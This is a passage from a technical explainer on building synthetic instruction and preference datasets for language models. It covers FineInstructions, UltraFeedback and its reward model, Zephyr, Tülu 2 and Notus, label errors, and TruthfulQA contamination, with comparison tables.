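| WikiHow articles | 47.1 | 49.6 | 51.1 | 51.0 |

Cycle-Instruct clearly beat the seed-based versions. Its small wins over complete pairs are less impressive, because GPT-4o mini had supplied the missing half of each pair in the last two rows. Genuine pairs worked better than Cycle-Instruct where they existed.

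All four collections were also much tidier than the open web. Two were existing instruction datasets with the questions and answers separated, so someone had already chosen useful text. The question-mark rule would work poorly elsewhere because it would classify "Explain why bread goes stale" as an answer and an advertisement that begins "Tired of stale bread?" as a question. The results show that a model can learn to pair good questions and answers without examples, but not that it can find them in ordinary web pages.

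### A billion pairs

The methods so far produce thousands of examples for use after pre-training, the stage in which a base model learns from raw text. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses instruction data for pre-training itself. It keeps most of the human wording and bases the form of its instructions on those written by real users.

They began with about 21.5 million questions and requests from sources such as Stack Exchange, Reddit, search engines and the WildChat and LMSYS chat logs. After removing harmful queries and text that overlapped with common benchmarks, they turned about 18 million queries into templates by replacing specific details with descriptions. "How do I store tomatoes so that they stay fresh?" might become "How do I store [a food] so that it stays fresh?" Llama 3.3 70B converted about 50,000 queries, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained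 on these examples converted the remainder. The smaller model also described the kind of document that could answer each template.

To match templates with documents, the team used embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with related content close together. One embedding of a long page would blur its different subjects, so each document gets six: one for the whole text and five for regions spread across it. In a document of $T$ tokens, the embedding for region $k$ gives the token at position $t$ a weight proportional to

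$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t - c_k}{0.05\,T}\right)^2\right), \qquad c_k = \frac{kT}{6}, \quad k = 1, \dots, 5$$

For a document of 1,200 tokens, the centres $c_k$ fall at tokens 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000. A token 60 places from a centre gets 61% of the centre's weight, and one 120 places away gets 14%. A template becomes a candidate if its similarity to one of the six embeddings exceeds 0.865. The system then samples from the candidates so that the mix of simple and complicated templates resembles real chats.

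A 3-billion-parameter model fills in each chosen template and picks out the answer from the document. At least 80% of the answer must be copied from the document, with a few words added so that it responds to the question. To save computing power, the model writes only the beginning and end of each excerpt, and a program copies the middle. Using excerpts also limits the amount of model-written text in the training data, because such text can degrade models over repeated rounds of training. A small judge model then scores each question-and-answer pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs scoring at least 4 stay in the dataset.

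The result is more than a billion pairs, but they are less varied than the 18 million templates suggest. The system used 4.3 million of them on the larger of the two web collections. About half of the instructions came from GooAQ, a set of search-engine questions, probably because short general questions fit many pages. Only 6% ask the model to carry out a task instead of answering a question, and 0.25% involve code. The answers also preserve people's mistakes along with their wording. In one published example, an answer about diabetes copies a forum post's misspellings, including "xerosomia" for xerostomia (dry mouth).

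### What the equal-token comparisons measure

Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on equal numbers of tokens. They kept about three pairs per document, so that the pairs used no more tokens than their source document. One comparison used the 23 billion tokens of web text used in Instruction Pre-Training, an earlier method that adds generated questions and answers to the end of each document. The other used about 300 billion tokens from Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's web collection, which also has model-rewritten versions.

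MixEval takes questions from academic tests and has a model mark the free-form answers. MT-Bench-101 gives answers to open-ended requests a score out of ten. The last column is the share of AlpacaEval comparisons that the FineInstructions model won against the model in that row.

| Training text | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **23 billion tokens** | | | | |
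| Ordinary documents | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8% | 16.7% | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| FineInstructions | 31.7% | 19.2% | 2.8 | – |
| **300 billion tokens** | | | | |
| Ordinary documents | 24.0% | 17.1% | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased documents | 22.8% | 18.4% | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Nemotron-CC questions and answers only | 27.1% | 18.9% | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Nemotron-CC's full mixture | 24.5% | 16.7% | 3.6 | 65.9% |
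| FineInstructions | 33.0% | 21.8% | 3.9 | – |

FineInstructions won every comparison, but the models trained on ordinary documents were tested as base models, without the SFT that normally teaches a model to answer. Patel and colleagues reply that the other synthetic methods also turn documents into questions and answers, and still lost. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison with those methods, though the questions they produce often make sense only beside the original document. It doesn't show how much of FineInstructions' lead over ordinary text would remain after SFT.

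The individual tests suggest that much of the gain comes from the model getting better at giving answers. On the 300-billion-token collection, FineInstructions raised the score on MMLU's multiple-choice questions from 28.0% to 45.2%, and on DROP, where the answer depends on a supplied passage, from 13.6% to 38.0%. On TriviaQA, where the model has to recall a fact without options or a passage, the score rose only from 20.4% to 20.9%, while training on Nemotron-CC's questions and answers gave 23.0%. On the smaller collection, FineInstructions raised the TriviaQA score from 3.2% to 13.2%, so the format may help a model learn facts when text is scarce.

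Comparisons across model sizes support the same conclusion. A 300-million-parameter model trained on FineInstructions scored 31.9% on MixEval, almost as much as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary documents (33.0%), though the small model almost certainly holds much less knowledge. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on FineInstructions still led the one trained on ordinary documents by almost ten points on MixEval and won 59% of their AlpacaEval comparisons, but it scored slightly lower on MT-Bench-101.

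Filtering with the judge had mixed results. On the larger collection, it raised the win rate against ordinary pre-training from 54.9% to 63.6% but barely changed the MixEval score. On the smaller one, the unfiltered version narrowly won the direct comparison.

The equal token counts also don't control for the strength of the models that wrote the data. Patel and colleagues used existing versions of the rival datasets, which other teams had made with different models, while their own small models had learned from Llama 3.3 70B. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested this factor directly. They had models of different sizes rewrite the same web text as maths problems with worked solutions, then trained new models on equal amounts of the result, mixed half and half with original text. The scores are averages over 12 tests:

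| Model trained | 270M rewriter | 1B rewriter | 4B rewriter | 12B rewriter | 27B rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B parameters | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 6.2B parameters | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

Increasing the rewriter's size beyond about 1 billion parameters barely improved results, and the format of the rewritten text mattered more. With the 1B rewriter and the 1.2B model, question-and-answer pairs scored 14.6, a Wikipedia-style paraphrase 13.1, and the source text alone 11.8. This makes it less likely that FineInstructions did better only because it used a stronger model, although a more complicated rewriting prompt benefited from a 4B model.

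For SFT, by contrast, a larger rewriter seems to help. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced Llama 2 70B Chat with the 7B version as the rewriter, win rates fell. The two results measure different things. A few thousand SFT examples set the style that an LLM judge will see, so a better writer helps, while pre-training text mainly has to present its content in a form that a model can learn from. An open project can therefore rewrite pre-training text with a small model of its own. Niklaus and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to produce 486 billion tokens, which they released. Rewriting SFT answers well still seems to require a strong chat model, and the project would have to follow that model's terms of use.

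## How was UltraFeedback built, and what did it show?

UltraFeedback is a preference dataset that uses GPT-4's judgements in place of expensive human ones. Researchers at Tsinghua University and several other institutions released it in October 2023. Anthropic had already used AI feedback in 2022 to make a model less harmful. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *UltraFeedback* that earlier preference data was too small or too narrow to improve a general chat model, so they aimed to make theirs large and varied.

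### Prompts and answers

They took 63,967 prompts from six public sources. The paper gives round numbers for most of these, so the shares are approximate.

| Source | Prompts | Share | What the prompts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 20,000 | 31% | Real users' messages to ChatGPT |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 16% | Prompts that ChatGPT made harder |
| UltraChat | 10,000 | 16% | Questions that ChatGPT wrote |
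| TruthfulQA | about 800 | 1% | Questions that invite a common misconception |
| FLAN and FalseQA | about 23,000 | 36% | Academic tasks, and questions with a false premise |

For each prompt, the team picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected an answer from each, which gave 255,864 answers. The pool had three commercial models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard), ten models built on LLaMA or Llama 2, and four others, including Falcon and Pythia.

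The choice of models matters because a reward model can learn to recognise a model's style instead of the quality of its answers. If the pool had contained only GPT-4 and Alpaca 7B, GPT-4 would have won nearly every comparison, and a reward model could have got most pairs right by recognising GPT-4's phrasing. Cui and colleagues therefore included models of different sizes from the same family. The 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat write in much the same style, but the largest usually gives better answers, so including them makes style a weaker guide to quality.

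This only partly solves the problem. Just three model families in the pool (Llama 2 Chat, WizardLM and UltraLM) came in more than one size. The GPT models also had the highest average scores on every quality measured, so an answer that sounded like GPT-4 was still likely to be rated highly.

To vary the answers further, the team added a randomly chosen principle to each model's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. They wrote one principle by hand for each kind of behaviour, and GPT-4 wrote ten more based on each. One principle was to admit uncertainty with words such as "perhaps", and another was to end the answer with a percentage showing how confident the model was.

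### Sixteen scores and a critique

GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- **Instruction-following:** does the answer do what the prompt asked, within any limits it set?
- **Truthfulness:** does it fit the facts and any text supplied, without contradicting itself?
- **Honesty:** does it sound as confident as it should, given what the model knows?
- **Helpfulness:** is it useful, informative and correct?

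A language model's scores can vary from one request to the next, so the team took several precautions. They gave GPT-4 a written description of each score so that a 3 would mean roughly the same thing each time. They also included all four answers to a prompt in the same request so that it could compare them, and required it to write a reason for each score.

In one published example, a user asks for the consensus on when to take vitamin D supplements. For instruction-following, GPT-4 gave Falcon 40B's answer 3 out of 5, its own answer 4, and the answers from Llama 2 70B Chat and UltraLM 13B 5 each. GPT-4 graded its own work on roughly a quarter of prompts (4 in 17), but it didn't favour itself here. It marked its own answer down for lack of detail, while the Llama answer was a long list of tips followed by two paragraphs of cautions. The user had asked one short question, so it isn't obvious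 that a more detailed answer followed the instruction better.

In a separate step, GPT-4 read each answer individually, wrote a critique in the role of a teacher, and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. The critique was supposed to suggest improvements without supplying the correct answer.

### From sixteen scores to a preference pair

Take the question "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" and four invented answers with invented scores:

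| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: explains that starch recrystallises fastest just above freezing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| B: gives the same cause in the middle of ten storage tips | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.50 |
| C: confirms that the fridge is bad for bread but gives no cause | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.25 |
| D: confidently says that the fridge dries bread out | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |

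A has the highest mean, so it becomes the chosen answer. The most widely used version of the dataset uses one of the other three, selected at random, as the rejected answer. Pairing A with D teaches a model to prefer a true explanation to a false one, while pairing it with B mostly teaches the model to be brief. The finished pair doesn't show which of the four qualities determined the preference.

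A plain average also gives truthfulness only a quarter of the weight. An answer that scores 2 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else averages 4.25, which beats an answer that scores 4 throughout.

Cui and colleagues used more of the data when they trained their own reward model, UltraRM. Four answers make six possible pairs, or 383,802 over the whole dataset, and they trained on 340,025. The missing 11% were probably ties. They also kept the size of each gap, by adding a margin $m$ to the usual reward-model loss:

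$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ grows with the difference between GPT-4's scores for the two answers, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the rescaling divides by 4, the largest possible difference, then $m$ is 0.06 for A against B and 0.69 for A against D. When UltraRM scores the chosen answer one point higher, the loss is 0.33 on the first pair and 0.55 on the second. Training therefore pushes UltraRM to leave a larger gap between its scores for A and D than between its scores for A and B.

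### How well did the reward model predict people's choices?

UltraRM started from Llama 2 13B. The team tested it on four datasets in which people had chosen between answers. The table shows how often each reward model picked the answer people preferred. Ziya has the best average of the earlier open models with results on all four datasets.

| Reward model | Anthropic Helpful | WebGPT | Summaries | Stanford SHP | Average |
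|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziya (LLaMA 7B) | 61.4% | 61.8% | 60.3% | 57.0% | 60.1% |
| OpenAssistant | 67.6% | – | 71.8% | 53.9% | – |
| UltraRM, UltraFeedback only | 66.7% | 65.1% | 66.8% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| UltraRM, with other open data | 71.0% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| Meta's private model (70B) | 72.0% | – | 75.5% | 80.0% | – |

An average of 66.8% is impressive for a model trained without human comparisons. But OpenAssistant's reward model did better on two of the three datasets for which it has a result, probably because it had trained on similar data. Cui and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that this version beats every other open model.

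The rise from 66.8% to 71.0% came mostly from tests that shared a source with the added human data. Accuracy rose by four to seven points on the tests drawn from Anthropic's comparisons, OpenAI's summaries and Stanford's collection of Reddit votes, which also supplied the added data. On WebGPT, where people compared answers to questions researched on the web, UltraRM had no matching training data, and accuracy rose by 0.1 points.

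In another version, the team kept the extra data but replaced the four-quality average with the overall score from the critique step. Accuracy on WebGPT fell from 65.2% to 62.0%. The team suggests that rating qualities separately is more precise, or that GPT-4 is more consistent when it sees all four answers together. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because GPT-4 gave the overall scores without rating qualities separately or seeing the answers together. The data company Argilla also noticed errors in the overall scores while browsing the dataset, and these may have contributed to the drop.

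### Using the scores to improve a chat model

UltraLM 13B is a LLaMA model trained on UltraChat. On the early version of AlpacaEval, its answers beat those of text-davinci-003 76.53% of the time. When it wrote two answers and UltraRM picked the better one, the win rate rose to 84.64%, and with sixteen answers it rose to 91.54%. The second answer therefore added about eight points, and the next fourteen together added about seven.

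In one example of this selection, a user asked what the @ sign does in Python. UltraLM's first answer was wrong and got a reward of −0.73. The best of two answers was partly right and got −0.10, and the best of sixteen correctly explained decorators and got 0.42. The best of sixteen was also shorter than the best of two, which Cui and colleagues offer as a sign that UltraRM doesn't simply reward length. A single hand-picked example can't show that, and the AlpacaEval scores aren't corrected for length.

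Best-of-16 sampling takes about sixteen times as much compute per answer. PPO moves that extra compute into training. UltraLM generated 512 answers to UltraFeedback's prompts in each of 80 rounds, and UltraRM scored them. The opponent in the table is text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval and ChatGPT on the other two tests.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
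| UltraLM 13B | 80.7% | 39.9% | 38.2% | 52.9% |
| UltraLM 13B after PPO | 86.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% | 69.7% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.7% | 56.4% | 54.0% | 67.7% |

A 13B model beat a 70B one on average, but this is weaker evidence for AI feedback than it looks. The large gains of 18 and 27 points came on questions from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, which had also supplied almost a third of the training prompts. On AlpacaEval, which was not a source of training prompts, the gain was under six points and the 70B model stayed well ahead.

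PPO barely changed UltraLM's average score on a set of question-answering and multiple-choice tests, which rose from 63.3% to 64.3%. The model gained 2.7 points on Natural Questions and lost 1.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' conclusion that most of a model's ability comes from pre-training. ChatGPT remained better at maths and code, which Cui and colleagues attribute to UltraLM's base model and to a lack of such prompts in UltraFeedback.

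UltraFeedback also used its written critiques to train a second model, UltraCM, which critiques answers. GPT-4 rated UltraCM's critiques 5.92 out of 7 on average, close to ChatGPT's 6.17 and above the 5.03 for Llama 2 13B Chat, which has the same base model. In a published example, Vicuna calculates a hotel bill for a stay from 5 pm to 10 am and counts 13 hours. UltraCM correctly points out that the stay lasts 17 hours but still scores the wrong answer 6 out of 10, so it seems to have been better at finding mistakes than at judging how serious they were.

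### Did people agree with GPT-4?

GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and also judged most of the models trained on it, so good results might only have meant that the models had learned GPT-4's preferences. To check this, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers and pick a winner or a tie. With three options, random guessing would agree with another judge a third of the time.

| Judges compared | Agreement |
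|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one student | 59.7% on average |
| Two students | 56.1% on average |
| GPT-4 and the majority of the students | 68.6% |
| One student and the majority of the other three judges | 60.3% to 63.3% |

GPT-4 agreed with a student about as often as the students agreed with one another. The small difference in its favour means little, since figures based on 400 pairs have a margin of error of about five points. GPT-4 also agreed with the majority more often than any student did. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual quirks, so a judge with fairly average tastes will do well on this measure.

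The study is better evidence about GPT-4 as a judge than about UltraFeedback's labels, because only 100 of the 400 pairs came from the dataset. The rest came from the three chat tests. Similar rates of agreement also don't mean that GPT-4 and people made similar mistakes. Random disagreements between people tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a model trained on one judge's labels will pick up any consistent bias the judge has.

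The results for UltraLM after PPO show signs of such differences. On the 266 test pairs where at least two students agreed, its average win rate was 67.3% according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to the students. The gaps were larger on some individual datasets and ran in opposite directions, though Cui and colleagues call the two sets of judgments mostly consistent. On Evol-Instruct, the win rate was 57.1% according to GPT-4 and 68.1% according to the students. On UltraChat, it was 61.0% according to GPT-4 and 46.3% according to the students. The average win rate according to Claude 3 Sonnet was higher than either, at 76.1%.

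GPT-4 and the students disagreed more clearly on coding, maths and logic questions, where GPT-4 called fewer ties and more losses for UltraLM. The team asked an expert to work out the correct answers, and counted a tie whenever both models were right or both were wrong. By that standard UltraLM won 42.1%, tied 26.3% and lost 31.6%, close to the students' verdicts. Those percentages fit a sample of 19 questions, or a small multiple of 19, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. But the shortage of ties in GPT-4's verdicts still matters for a preference dataset. If GPT-4 picks a winner between two equally correct solutions, training on that pair rewards something other than correctness.

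### Zephyr

Results with UltraRM and PPO showed that the scores were useful, but many more people used UltraFeedback with DPO, which needs only a file of preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, but no prominent open chat model used it until Zephyr in October. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Hugging Face trained Mistral 7B, a strong new base model, in two stages.

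For SFT, they first trained on all of UltraChat. The resulting model made capitalisation mistakes and often began with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalisation in the data, removed the unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

They then binarised UltraFeedback as in the bread example, with the highest mean score as the chosen answer and a random one of the other three as the rejected answer. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the pairs too easy and too alike. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, a 2025 paper that uses the published file, instead describes the chosen answer as the one with the highest overall score. The difference matters because the overall scores contain errors. Each training run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

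Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for Llama 2 70B Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on more than a million human comparisons. On AlpacaEval it won 90.6% of the time, two points below the Llama model. It was much weaker than the commercial models at maths and coding.

To find out which stage mattered, Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one pass through the data at each stage:

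| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on the pairs | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO can't replace SFT. The model trained with DPO alone could answer a question, but then kept printing the markers that separate the turns of a chat. In the last two rows, both models were trained on the same chosen answers. Training the model to copy those answers made it worse, while training it to prefer them to rejected ones made it better, at least on MT-Bench. Most of the value of this dataset was therefore in the comparison. The chosen answer was only the best of four attempts by randomly selected models, and sometimes all four were mediocre.

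Tunstall and colleagues write that DPO gave "a large increase in both benchmarks", but on AlpacaEval it added 0.4 points, well within the standard error of 1.2. Zephyr reached its better final score after three passes through the preference pairs. By then, the model ranked the preferred response higher in almost every training pair. This would normally suggest harmful overfitting, but its chat scores didn't fall.

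### Tülu 2

A month later, the Allen Institute for AI tried the same method on larger models. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 on a mixture of 326,154 public examples, then ran DPO on the binarised UltraFeedback with Zephyr's settings. The table gives scores before and after DPO. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages, and the last column gives the average length of AlpacaEval answers in characters.

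| Size | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | MMLU | TydiQA | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9 → 85.1 | 6.30 → 6.27 | 50.4 → 50.7 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 1,248 → 1,437 |
| 13B | 78.9 → 89.5 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 1,034 → 1,414 |
| 70B | 86.6 → 95.1 | 7.49 → 7.89 | 67.3 → 67.8 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 1,011 → 1,414 |

The 70B model was the largest publicly released model trained with DPO at the time, and it had the best MT-Bench score of any open model. DPO, like PPO, hardly changed the model's knowledge. Some of the AlpacaEval gain probably comes from length, since answers grew by 15% to 40%, though they were still about half as long as Zephyr's. The 7B model gained eleven points on AlpacaEval and nothing on MT-Bench, so whether DPO appeared to help depended on the test, even when the judge was the same.

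The main drop was on TydiQA, where the largest model lost almost 18 points. Ivison and colleagues blame the mostly English training data and suggest adding other languages. They left TruthfulQA out of their comparisons because UltraFeedback contains that test's questions.

Neither UltraFeedback nor Zephyr included data meant to teach safety. On a test that tries to provoke hateful text about particular groups, Zephyr gave toxic answers 64% of the time. The 7B Tülu 2 model did so only 0.5% of the time after DPO on the same UltraFeedback pairs, so UltraFeedback is unlikely to be the cause of Zephyr's toxic answers. The two models had different bases and SFT data, and Lambert, who worked on both, points to the removal of refusals from Zephyr's SFT set.

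In Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, Lambert attributed much of DPO's sudden success to a very low learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the model. Both teams used 0.0000005, hundreds of times lower than a common default. He also suspected that something about UltraFeedback made DPO work well, but couldn't say what. His main worry was that GPT-4 had both rated the training pairs and judged the tests, which he thought could be a form of contamination that is hard to measure.

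### A standard ingredient

Other projects soon copied the recipe. A year after Zephyr and Tülu 2, the blog post *Tülu 3* described UltraFeedback as arguably still the best preference data in open recipes, and took this as a sign that open work had stalled. The Allen Institute's next preference dataset kept the same design but updated the models. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) reports that GPT-4o judged answers drawn from a pool of 22 models.

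That newer dataset has since outperformed the original. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, ran DPO with several open datasets under identical settings and averaged the results over 14 tests. A Llama 3.1 8B model's average rose from 50.1 to 51.4 with UltraFeedback and to 54.0 with the Tülu 3 data. A Qwen 2.5 7B model's average rose from 56.6 to 58.4 with UltraFeedback and to 59.6 with the Tülu 3 data. Both models had already been trained on Tülu 3's SFT examples, which may have given its preference data some advantage. Researchers still use UltraFeedback to compare training methods. For example, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses the binarised version, with about 61,100 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing.

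## How far can UltraFeedback's labels be trusted?

In late 2023, staff at Argilla sorted UltraFeedback's chosen answers by score and noticed that some of the top-rated ones were bad. GPT-4's written critiques of these answers were very negative, but their overall scores were listed as 10 out of 10. Argilla found hundreds of such cases and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000. It reported the fault to UltraFeedback's makers and to the Hugging Face team behind Zephyr.

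Two thousand answers are less than 1% of the dataset's 255,864. But an answer scored 10 nearly always beats the other three answers to its prompt, so up to about 3% of the preference pairs could have a bad answer marked as preferred.

Argilla's announcement doesn't explain how the fault arose. Most likely, a 1 turned into a 10 somewhere between GPT-4's reply and the published file, for example because a program dropped the decimal point in "1.0". You would expect to find a very negative critique next to a 1.

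### Two ways to pick the chosen answer

The fault matters only to people who binarise UltraFeedback by the overall score instead of the mean of the four separate ratings. The table adds invented overall scores to the earlier invented answers about bread, with a fault in the score for D.

| Answer | Mean of the four ratings | Overall score with the fault | Correct overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
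| A: explains the cause | 4.75 | 8 | 8 |
| B: explains the cause among ten storage tips | 4.50 | 8 | 8 |
| C: gives no cause | 3.25 | 6 | 6 |
| D: confidently gives a false cause | 2.00 | 10 | 1 |

Choosing by the mean selects A. Choosing by the faulty overall score selects D, so DPO would train the model to prefer a false explanation. Correcting the score rules out D but leaves A and B tied, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

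The Zephyr paper describes using the mean, but Argilla reports that Zephyr's file used the overall score. Argilla is almost certainly right, because when it rebuilt the pairs with the mean, the chosen answer changed for about half of the prompts. That could hardly have happened if the file had already used the mean.

The faulty scores can explain only a few percentage points of that change. GPT-4 gave the ratings and the overall scores in separate steps, so the two would often disagree even without errors. Overall scores also produce many ties. *Optimizing Alignment with Less* (2024) found that, among 3,268 UltraFeedback answers, overall scores from 1 to 6 were fairly rare for many models. If each of four answers were equally likely to get a 7, 8, 9 or 10, two or more would share the top score 44% of the time. Djuhera and colleagues note that some UltraFeedback pairs contain two answers with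 the same score.

### Notus and Zephyr

Argilla used the new pairs to train a model called Notus, starting from the same SFT model as Zephyr and using the same recipe, so only the preference data differed.

| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| ARC (school science) | 62.03 | 64.59 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 84.36 | 84.78 |
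| MMLU (knowledge) | 61.07 | 63.03 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.45 | 54.37 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 77.74 | 79.40 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| DROP (reading) | 9.66 | 8.91 |

These differences are small. The gap on AlpacaEval is less than the standard error of about one point, and the lead over Claude 2 that Argilla advertised is only 0.06 points. Notus is ahead by an average of 0.7 points across the seven tests below AlpacaEval, or by 1.4 points without TruthfulQA, whose questions are in the training data of both models. This lead may be a real improvement, but it's hard to be sure with only one training run per model.

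Replacing half of the chosen answers had so little effect probably because many of the replacements were near-ties like A and B, where either answer is reasonable to prefer. The rejected answer was a random one of the other three, and would often be worse than both. Cui and colleagues also found that switching their reward model to the overall scores lowered its average accuracy by only 1.1 points.

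### Test questions in the training data

UltraFeedback's prompts include all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Cui and colleagues disclosed this, but other teams trained on the data and then reported TruthfulQA scores as if their models had never seen the questions.

Ivison and colleagues had left TruthfulQA out of their Tülu 2 comparisons for this reason. Lambert, who was on that team, also reported the problem to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by Hugging Face. In a post titled *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, he warned that the overlap probably gave models such as Zephyr an unrealistic boost. Someone asked him for a list of affected models, but the discussion was later closed for inactivity. Argilla added a warning that the TruthfulQA scores of Notus and Zephyr were probably inaccurate.

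The labels, like the questions, could leak information about the test. Cui and colleagues chose TruthfulQA partly because its reference answers make it easier to judge whether a response is as confident as it should be. A preference label based on those reference answers reveals some information about the test's correct answers.

But there isn't much evidence that the leak raised scores by a lot. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained a Tülu 2 model on different parts of UltraFeedback and measured its truthfulness:

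| Preference data | Pairs | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.6 |
| TruthfulQA prompts only | 811 | 55.7 |
| FalseQA prompts only | 2,339 | 60.8 |
| FLAN prompts only | 20,939 | 62.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 69.3 |

The model improved when trained on unrelated prompts but not when trained on the test's own questions. This doesn't rule out a leak, since 811 pairs may be too few to change a model much. The training data in the last row may not include the test questions. The six sources contain 63,966 prompts in total, so about 3,000 are missing from the 60,908, and someone may have removed them to clean the data. If the test questions were among those removed, the model gained almost 13 points without training on them.

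Results with the Tülu 3 preference data also suggest that TruthfulQA scores can rise without a leak. *SmolTulu* (2024) reports 0.61% contamination with TruthfulQA in that data, which would be five of the 817 questions. Yet in Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, training on the Tülu 3 data raised a Llama model's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.8, while UltraFeedback raised it by only 3.4 points. TruthfulQA scores from models trained on the original UltraFeedback are still unreliable, because nobody has separated the effect of the leak from that of preference training.

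Cleaned versions are easy to find. Hugging Face's *Preference Datasets for DPO* lists three from Argilla. The first uses the mean rating, the second also removes the TruthfulQA prompts, and the third keeps every rejected answer instead of a random one, which gives up to three pairs per prompt. The Allen Institute has its own cleaned file. But the original file is still in circulation, and a model's description may not make clear which version its makers used. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, a user named YodelJudo had to ask whether a model trained on the original file had the same problem.

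### Five datasets with the same training

Djuhera and colleagues wanted to know how common bad pairs were in open preference data generally. They compared UltraFeedback with four other datasets:

- **Tülu 3's preference data**, a large mixture from more than seven sources, including UltraFeedback.
- **ORPO**, a mixture of high-scoring pairs named after a training method.
- **HelpSteer2**, with ratings from people. Djuhera and colleagues turned the mean ratings into pairs.
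- **Code-Preference-Pairs**, in which the chosen answer is working code and the rejected one is the same code with a bug added.

The table adds these other datasets to the Tülu 3 and UltraFeedback results given earlier for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Every run used the same settings and one pass through the data. Each score is an average over 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, maths and code.

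| Preference data | Size | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Tülu 3 | 272,898 pairs | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 pairs | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |

Tülu 3's data ranked first with both models, but it is more than four times as large as UltraFeedback, so it gave the models many more training updates. HelpSteer2 is smaller than UltraFeedback and gave them fewer. The table can therefore help readers choose which dataset to download, but it is poor evidence of which labelling method works best. The average also hides large differences between tasks. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered its score on ARC's difficult science questions from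 55.0 to 45.1.

As a check on the labels, a reward model called FsfairX scored both answers in every pair. In four of the datasets, it gave the chosen answer the higher score only 70% to 80% of the time. It agreed with the labels in Code-Preference-Pairs more often, probably because a bug is easier to identify than a slightly less helpful answer.

Djuhera and colleagues call FsfairX independent, but its training data included UltraFeedback. That overlap probably made it more likely to agree with UltraFeedback's labels, so a fully independent model might have disagreed with them even more.

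### Does disagreement mean the label is wrong?

A reward model makes mistakes too. Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, that the dataset's labels are right with probability $p$, that the reward model is right with probability $q$, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If 90% of the labels are right and the reward model is right 80% of the time, they agree on $0.72 + 0.02 = 74\%$ of pairs, which is in the range Djuhera and colleagues found. The other 26% is made up of 8% where the label is wrong and 18% where the reward model is wrong. Deleting every pair they disagree on would remove more than two good labels for each bad one.

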